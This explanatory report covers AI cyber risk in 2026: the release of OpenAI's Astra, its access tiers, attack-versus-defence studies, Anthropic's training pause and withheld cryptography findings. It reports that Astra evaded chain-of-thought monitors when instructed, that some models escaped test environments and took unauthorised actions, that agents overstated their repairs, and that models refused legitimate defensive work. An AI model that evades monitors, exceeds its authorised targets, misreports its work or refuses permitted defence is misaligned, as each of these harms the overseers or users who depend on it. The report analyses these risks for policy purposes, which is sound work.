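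OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. The tests were artificial, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor overall. But its chain of thought had become a less reliable source of warnings just as OpenAI was extending the monitoring to its customers.

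### Was it reasonable to release a Critical model?

One argument for release is that OpenAI keeps control of a model that runs on its own computers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse of such models is relatively low-stakes, because a developer would probably notice small-scale misuse before it grew and could then withdraw the model.

This argument works well for attacks that need the model's help throughout. It is weaker for exploits, because an attacker can keep using an exploit after losing access to the model. If an attack spreads by itself, the first serious misuse could already be large. OpenAI restricts exploit-building more tightly than ordinary code review, which is consistent with this difference.

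OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing the model. Forlini reports that the company regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's own leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, based on an internal report that included details the company did not publish.

### Who could use Astra, and for what

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Developers and paying ChatGPT users would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

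What people could do with the model depended on their access:

- A small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies.
- Approved Daybreak customers could use it for common defensive tasks, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to expand access to more advanced work through Daybreak Blue, the tier it recommends for most defenders.
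- Other users could have it review code for security problems, but its safeguards blocked requests to create exploits.

OpenAI tested how much Daybreak Blue would change the model's behaviour. The table shows the share of requests that each model completed.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
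| Imitate an attacker to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models completed every request to find, analyse or patch vulnerabilities, but Astra completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of more advanced security work.

The tiers use the same underlying model and differ almost entirely in their safeguards. OpenAI can therefore give defenders more help without building a separate model for them. But an attacker who took over a Blue account could also get help with most requests for exploits, unless OpenAI's monitoring intervened.

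### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". The safeguards could interrupt defensive work, long-running tasks and even work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user might be able to review the action and let the model continue, but the task would stop for a developer using OpenAI's API, which connects other software to the model.

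A researcher without Blue access could almost never get Astra to write an exploit to confirm a suspected flaw. The researcher could still report the flaw, but the software's maintainers, many of them already overloaded with reports, would have to check it themselves.

Defenders had complained about refusals before Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models. When Hugging Face responded to the July break-in, Anthropic's models refused to help, so Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead, according to Forlini. This shows a weakness of tiered access, since a company may have no time to apply for approval in an emergency.

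### How access changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

On 5 November, OpenAI extended early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers. It released GPT-6 Cyber the same day, at first only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for more offensive work such as penetration testing. Riley reported that in an early search of Firefox, the new model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla had already fixed many of them.

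OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher authorised. In a test without safety instructions, it went outside those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The next version released to customers was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that developers and users of several paid ChatGPT plans could use it that day. OpenAI did not give selected Daybreak organisations the general model first, as it had in September.

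GPT-6.2 Astra scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, and OpenAI rated it Critical as well. The faster release let more people use the stronger model immediately, but the public version had tighter safeguards meant to give them less help with riskier cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday use, which it released on the same day at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token. It had rated GPT-6 Sol only High in September. GPT-6.2 Sol came out within 11 weeks of the release of OpenAI's first Critical-rated model.

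## Studies of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Most of the tests behind the release decisions measured how well a model could attack software rather than repair it. But restricting a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers, so the value of a restriction depends partly on which side the model would have helped more. Few researchers have directly compared how much models help each side.

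### Flaws with no published solution

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, asked AI agents to exploit and to repair the same flaws. The researchers built five test environments around flaws with no published solution, to avoid flaws that might be in the models' training data. Four contained flaws they had investigated in software they knew well, including some they had reported privately and the makers had not yet fixed. For the fifth, they built their own variant of a protocol.

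Each agent had three hours per task. Attacking agents had to submit an exploit, and defending agents a repair that stopped attacks and kept the software working. The researchers wrote programs that scored each submission from 0 to 1, with partial credit, so no AI model graded another's work. The comparison covered seven combinations of a model and the agent software that ran it.

Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32). Attack scored higher in the other three (0.19 to 0, 0.33 to 0 and 0.60 to 0.08). On average across all five, attack scored 0.16 higher.

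That average depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. In two further environments that tested cryptographic weaknesses, repair led by 0.60 and 0.20. Heldt and colleagues chose software they understood rather than a random sample, so a different choice could have put repair ahead overall.

The scores for the two roles also measure different things. An attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender has to close the flaw without breaking anything else. One agent scored zero because its repair stopped the attacks but damaged a normal function of the program. A lead of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean the models were 16% better at attacking. The scores are more useful for comparing models in the same role.

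### Attack and repair on 209 public flaws

Heldt and colleagues ran a larger test on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. They scored each attempt only as pass or fail. An attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of an exploit, which is a lower bar than taking control of a machine. A repair passed if the repaired program could be built and no longer showed those signs.

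GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favour defenders mainly because it was weaker at attack. On these flaws, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex using the same agent software, but only three more successful repairs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both may have seen some of the solutions in training.

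The results varied by type of flaw here too. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, but repaired only 11.

### Repairs that fail against a second attack

In a separate experiment, one agent repaired a program and another then attacked it again. The attacker could read the repair and had the original exploit when one was available. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

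This result probably exaggerates the attackers' advantage. The attacker also won if the repaired program would not build or no longer worked properly. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so they can't say how many of the 115 wins came from a new attack that got past a sound repair. The agents also continued from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent trials.

Another measurement avoids part of this problem. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals in which the defender's code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (about 18%), at least one other exploit succeeded, so stopping the known exploit was not enough to show that a program was safe. Some of these intervals captured unfinished work, so the failure rate for final repairs could be different.

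The agents' own reports were not a reliable check either. Agents reported a complete repair in 12 of the scored cases on the unpublished flaws, but nine of those repairs earned less than full marks. So maintainers who receive AI-written fixes still have to check them.

All these experiments tested models working alone. A maintainer who knows the program might quickly correct a faulty repair, and a skilled attacker might do the same with a faulty exploit, so the results don't show how much AI helps either of them.

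### Did refusals lower OpenAI's scores?

The table shows the average scores on the unpublished flaws. Each row rests on only nine or ten comparisons.

| Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI model through Daybreak Blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

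GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score is surprisingly low for a model that had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Refusals may be the cause, because in OpenAI's own tests GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards completed only 5% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real.

Heldt and colleagues do not report how often models refused the tasks on unpublished flaws. They excluded from the cryptography results any runs that a provider had blocked, but they describe no such exclusion for the unpublished flaws. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect refusals.

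The attack score through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for verified defenders, is evidence against this explanation. Blue had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on those exploit requests to 90%, so if refusals were the main problem, it should have raised the attack score too, but the score stayed at 0.13. However, Blue barely changed the completion rate on requests for more advanced security work, which may have included some of the attack tasks.

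The cause remains unclear, so the OpenAI scores are poor evidence of how well OpenAI's models can carry out attacks. If refusals were the cause, the safeguards were working, and the table compares the help customers could get from each model rather than the models' full abilities.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Three Chinese models scored close to Opus 5 on attack, and two of them, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are open-weight. Restricting Opus 5 would have done little to hinder attackers on these tasks. But the table includes no Mythos model, so it doesn't show whether open-weight models had caught up with the ones Anthropic actually restricted.

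*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest models with strong hacking skills.

Estimates of the overall lag are fairly close. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

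The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic had expected many companies to catch up in six to 12 months, and on these ranges at least one did so slightly sooner.

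AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". Even if the lag stays the same, the danger grows because the models that anyone can download keep improving. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anthropic's researchers had used the restricted Mythos Preview for similar work in an earlier test on Windows fixes.

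Open-weight models may also refuse less often. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

It is harder to tell whether open-weight models are already causing more harm. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. But Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into fixing software, and disclosures alone don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

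### Trials comparing people with and without AI

Few trials have compared how well people attack systems with and without AI, and the randomised ones are small. The largest, RAND's trial with 157 participants, found mostly statistically insignificant uplift. Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, while technically trained participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, so it may have helped them more with starting than with finishing.

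An insignificant result in a trial of this size does not mean that AI made no difference. Suppose 40 novices have AI and 40 do not, and that 38% of the first group and 20% of the second complete an attack. These numbers are invented, but the gap is the 18 points that RAND observed among novices on the easiest attack. The 95% confidence interval is then:

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.18 ± 0.19

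The true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 37 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect, researchers would need about 96 novices in each group, more people than took part in the whole RAND trial.

The RAND results also went out of date quickly. Participants had used AI only as a chatbot, and eight hours had rarely been enough for the harder attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running on two public models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

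This study tested AI agents and was not a new trial with novices. But if an agent can do the whole task, a novice mainly needs to be able to install it and tell it what to do. The challenges had no active defenders, so the result applies best to neglected, unmonitored systems. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that testing only attacks doesn't measure how much AI helps defenders.

The penetration testing trial with 40 people found a much larger benefit. Yu and colleagues scored each finding by its severity, and participants with AI averaged 66 points, against 27 for those without. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 matched pairs, but the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI. Unlike the RAND participants, these testers had a model that the researchers had chosen because it rarely refused authorised security work.

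AI also made the testers less careful about what they attacked. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 went outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505 out-of-bounds actions in the AI group. A professional tester could damage a client's systems or break the law this way. This drawback affects defenders almost exclusively, because criminals don't limit themselves to permitted targets.

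Other comparisons were larger or more realistic in some ways but were not randomised. In a 72-hour hacking competition, 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams chose which category to enter, so stronger teams may have been more likely to use AI. Hack The Box, which organised the competition, also drew a commercial lesson from it in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report for security executives.

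In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience, who was also one of the two authors, and compared the student's results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The student found that AI made it easier to get started. One person's experience can suggest how AI helps a beginner, but it can't show how often AI helps beginners in general.

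Developers' safety documents add little evidence of this kind. The main hacking tests behind OpenAI's High and Critical ratings measured models working alone. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) went somewhat further, combining automated tests, including 40 capture-the-flag challenges, with studies involving human experts. Studies with experts measure uplift only if they also include people working without the model.

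None of these trials measured how much faster defenders could find and fix flaws with AI. Without that measurement, even a perfect trial of attackers could not show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Because trials are slow and expensive, some researchers estimate the added risk with a mathematical model instead. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state. For each, they estimated the expected yearly loss:

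loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They broke the chance of success down further, using a standard list of 14 attacker goals, such as getting in, gaining more privileges and moving through the network. The attacker must succeed at every step in the scenario, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step, given success at the step before. If an attack has five steps with an 80% chance each, the attacker succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the total rises to about 59%, so a modest improvement at every step can nearly double the number of successful attacks.

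Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI from past cases, threat reports and expert review. Nine cybersecurity experts then judged how AI would change each number in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They considered hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how much an AI that could solve each one would help an attacker. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each number, discussed their differences, and then estimated again.

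For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five professional personas. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. Finally, the researchers drew thousands of random values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

The best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or consistently raise one of the four factors more than the others. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' assessments, AI tools could hinder the attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average, so part of the fall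 came from the method.

Multiplication also magnifies disagreements. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20% and another thinks it raises each by 50%. The first expects losses to double, and the second expects them to grow fivefold:

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1 and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

In the one scenario that both groups estimated, human experts predicted a much bigger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as big. The simulated experts might therefore have underestimated the increase in the other eight scenarios, but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

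These studies also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI and left out any improvement in defence. The results are therefore estimates of what attackers could gain if nobody responded. They can't show which side benefits more, or how much a restriction would reduce the harm.

### How long defenders should have a head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modeled release timing with both an attacker and a defender. A developer decides how many weeks before general release to give defenders a new AI model. The attacker and defender then race to deal with the same flaw.

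The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a fix, test the fix and release it, after which users take about nine more weeks to install it. Each side can try one step a week. If a step has probability p of succeeding in a given week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. With the rates that Landolt and colleagues used for Mythos Preview, the average times are:

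exploit ready = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

fix released = 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The table applies the same calculation to three release decisions. Anyone without Mythos Preview uses the older Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

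On average, defenders fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it only when defenders alone have the new AI model. Giving it to everyone speeds up both sides, but the attacker still finishes first because an attack takes fewer steps than a fix. The attacker also finishes first when no one has the AI model. The full analysis also allows attackers to work backwards from a released fix to an exploit, and both sides to choose between several flaws.

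For Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was calculated to be 24 weeks. This reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 per week under immediate public release to 0.27. When the researchers varied the rates, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulations.

The 168-day figure is much less certain than the case for early access. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start fell to 84 days. The figure also depends on how much is lost by delaying a release, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure and had to assume. Five simulated experts running on GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly probabilities of success from benchmark results. The study is also not fully independent support for the others, because Landolt co-wrote the study by Heldt and colleagues, and Mario Fritz co-wrote both of those studies and worked on the risk model by Murray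 and colleagues.

The model's assumptions favour early access in other ways. It assumes that every defender gets the new AI model and no attacker does, whereas Project Glasswing reached a small fraction of defenders and unauthorised users gained access on the first day. It also assumes a single developer, so no rival can end the defenders' head start by releasing a similar AI model.

Landolt and colleagues may also have been too optimistic about the speed of repairs. The rates for writing and testing fixes affected their results most, and they assumed that a defender with Mythos Preview had a 31% chance each week of writing a fix. But agents scored zero for repair in two of the five environments that Heldt and colleagues built. Seven months after Glasswing began, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known fix.

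If defenders are slower than the model assumes, they may need a longer head start, but a single developer may not be able to provide one. The recommended head start of 168 days is already about five and a half months, and open-weight models trail frontier models by roughly four to seven months.

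## Anthropic's training delay and the withheld cryptography findings

Most earlier restrictions applied to models that companies had already trained, but in late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding the details of mathematical weaknesses they had found while testing unreleased models.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement's key paragraph on pretraining.

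News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a training delay. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the company as holding back the release of its latest model, and CNN's report also led with paused releases.

Anthropic's six-week delay applied only to training. Amodei wrote separately that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Its existing models stayed on sale.

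The delays addressed several different risks:

| What Anthropic held back | What it wanted to improve first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Security of the model's weights | Someone steals the model |
| Pretraining of the next model | Alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as intended | The model itself does harm |
| General release of new models | Misuse classifiers | Customers use a model to do harm |
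| Full internal use of one model | Testing, monitoring and controls | The model takes unauthorised actions inside the company |

Only the release pause was mainly about misuse by customers. Theft also raises the risk of hacking, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Alignment is a broader concern that overlaps with hacking. Johnson notes that models from several companies had escaped their test environments that summer and in some cases hacked into real systems.

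Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the training delay. Nolan (2026) reported in September on an earlier pause, in which Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AISI cybersecurity test. OpenAI had also paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in.

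### What Anthropic did with the time

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came from the teams that train models and make them run efficiently. The company had already moved dozens of others from the same teams in recent months. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic was also replacing some outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal.

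Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if, in its own judgement, it had not made satisfactory progress on safety and security by January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, so the next model may be delayed by less than six weeks.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. This measure addresses the risk that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can control, rather than the risk of hacking. Amodei recommended that legislation set a period of more than 60 days.

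### Was the delay good for business?

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged the familiar accusations that Anthropic's warnings were hype or a bid for favourable regulation. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slowdown was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to every developer could help the leader stay ahead.

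Karpf wrote before the training delay, which applied only to Anthropic. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company went public, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic therefore had new shareholders to reassure about safety, but also a strong incentive to release products quickly.

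One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

Amodei responded to such charges by saying that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. However, Deutscher reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, so the delay would set Anthropic back less.

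Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took the middle position that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. The public evidence does not show what Anthropic's computers were doing during the delay, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic did so here. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. If that access covers training schedules, they could check whether the delay was real.

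Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States sought an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Both were mainly worried about people losing control of far more capable AI, so their objections have little bearing on whether six weeks is enough to protect a model from thieves.

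### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. These findings showed why thieves might want such a model.

Much of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to compute in one direction and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the two primes from their product. RSA, which is widely used, depends on this problem. Such systems let a browser and a website agree on a secret key over a public connection, and let software makers sign updates so that users can check where they came from.

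The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Unlike a flaw in one program, which its maker can fix, a weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Users usually have to switch to a different algorithm.

Replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve systems already exist. Quantum computers could one day break both, so post-quantum cryptography uses problems that researchers expect to remain hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has published post-quantum standards. The two companies said their findings did not affect these standards, because the new algorithms rely on different mathematics.

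Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They withheld the exact dates of the discoveries and gave no estimate of how much computing power an attack would need. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

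Anthropic had been much more open about two other results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither result affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

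Publication also lets other people check a result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public cannot run code or examine a proof for the December findings.

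### Who was told, and in what order

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. They said they had done so "promptly" and then consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They withheld the dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the gap was.

The government disclosed the discoveries on 2 December without naming the companies that had made them. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received a briefing. That night, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged all organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible.

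The US government also briefed Britain's NCSC. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the agency considered the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their role three days after the NSA's warning.

US officials seemed to disagree about the danger. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

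They may be compatible, because the NSA was describing the combined threat from the new discoveries and future quantum computers. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a weakness can matter now even if nobody can exploit it for years.

It is also unclear which systems are at risk. Prince advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026).

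An attack can weaken a system without breaking it. Suppose the best known attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps and a new one needs only 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is more than 250 million times faster, but a computer doing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years:

2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10¹² steps per second ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ seconds ≈ 40 billion years

These numbers are invented, and the real attacks may be much more or much less practical. Even a purely theoretical attack is a reason to prepare, because other researchers often improve on the first version.

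### Moving to post-quantum standards

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems in several years, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The NSA also wanted operators to build systems in which they can easily replace one algorithm with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This would make the next switch faster if someone found a weakness in the new standards.

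A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why some organisations have to move long before an attack is practical. Encrypted data is in danger if:

years it must stay secret + years the switch will take > years until attackers can read it

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years and needs two years to switch to new encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in eight. The last record it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until year 12, but an attacker who has saved a copy can read it from year 8, four years too early. That exposure falls to three years if secrecy about the method delays attackers by a year, or if the hospital finishes the switch a year earlier. Neither step protects data that attackers have already copied and that must stay secret for decades.

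### The NSA's request and Goldwasser's argument

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The agency reportedly wanted to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

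A pause could reduce the risk of leaks and give organisations time to switch before researchers find more weaknesses. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it could benefit from weaknesses that few others know about. There is no public evidence that this motivated the request, but this conflict of interest is a reason not to leave disclosure decisions to the NSA alone.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser supported careful disclosure, but said nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking, she argued, others might find the same weaknesses and tell no one. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their statement.

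Green had also argued in July that, because the world was already replacing its old public-key algorithms, there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking them (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a proposed replacement has a weakness, as HAWK did, it is much easier to deal with before billions of devices depend on the algorithm. A long pause would give up some of that benefit.

Goldwasser makes a strong case against stopping all research, but doesn't show that every researcher needs access to the results. A small, secure team could continue the search while the companies kept the methods secret. The hardest question is who else should belong to that team, because independent cryptographers might notice risks that the two companies and the NSA missed.

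### Withholding a finding or withholding a model

A rival could probably rediscover one mathematical weakness sooner than it could build a model as capable as the one that found it. It might use a weaker model and many more attempts, or rely on human mathematicians. The timing is harder to predict, because researchers have estimated how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking, but not how long it would take others to rediscover a secret mathematical result.

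Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that other well-equipped groups could too. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Their public warnings also help rivals a little, because they reveal that there are weaknesses to find and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look.

The number of groups searching matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose ten groups are looking for a weakness, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding it in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds within six months is:

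1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the warnings double each group's monthly chance of discovery to 4%, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show why a secret may not last even when any one group is unlikely to discover it.

A leaked finding is also harder to contain than unauthorised access to a model. Anthropic could cut off the outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview, but people who have read a leaked method will still know it.

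Keeping a cryptographic finding secret does little harm to most defenders, because they can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. Withholding a model harms them more, because they often need one to find the flaws they have to fix. The main drawback of keeping the affected algorithms secret is that organisations can't tell which systems to switch first.

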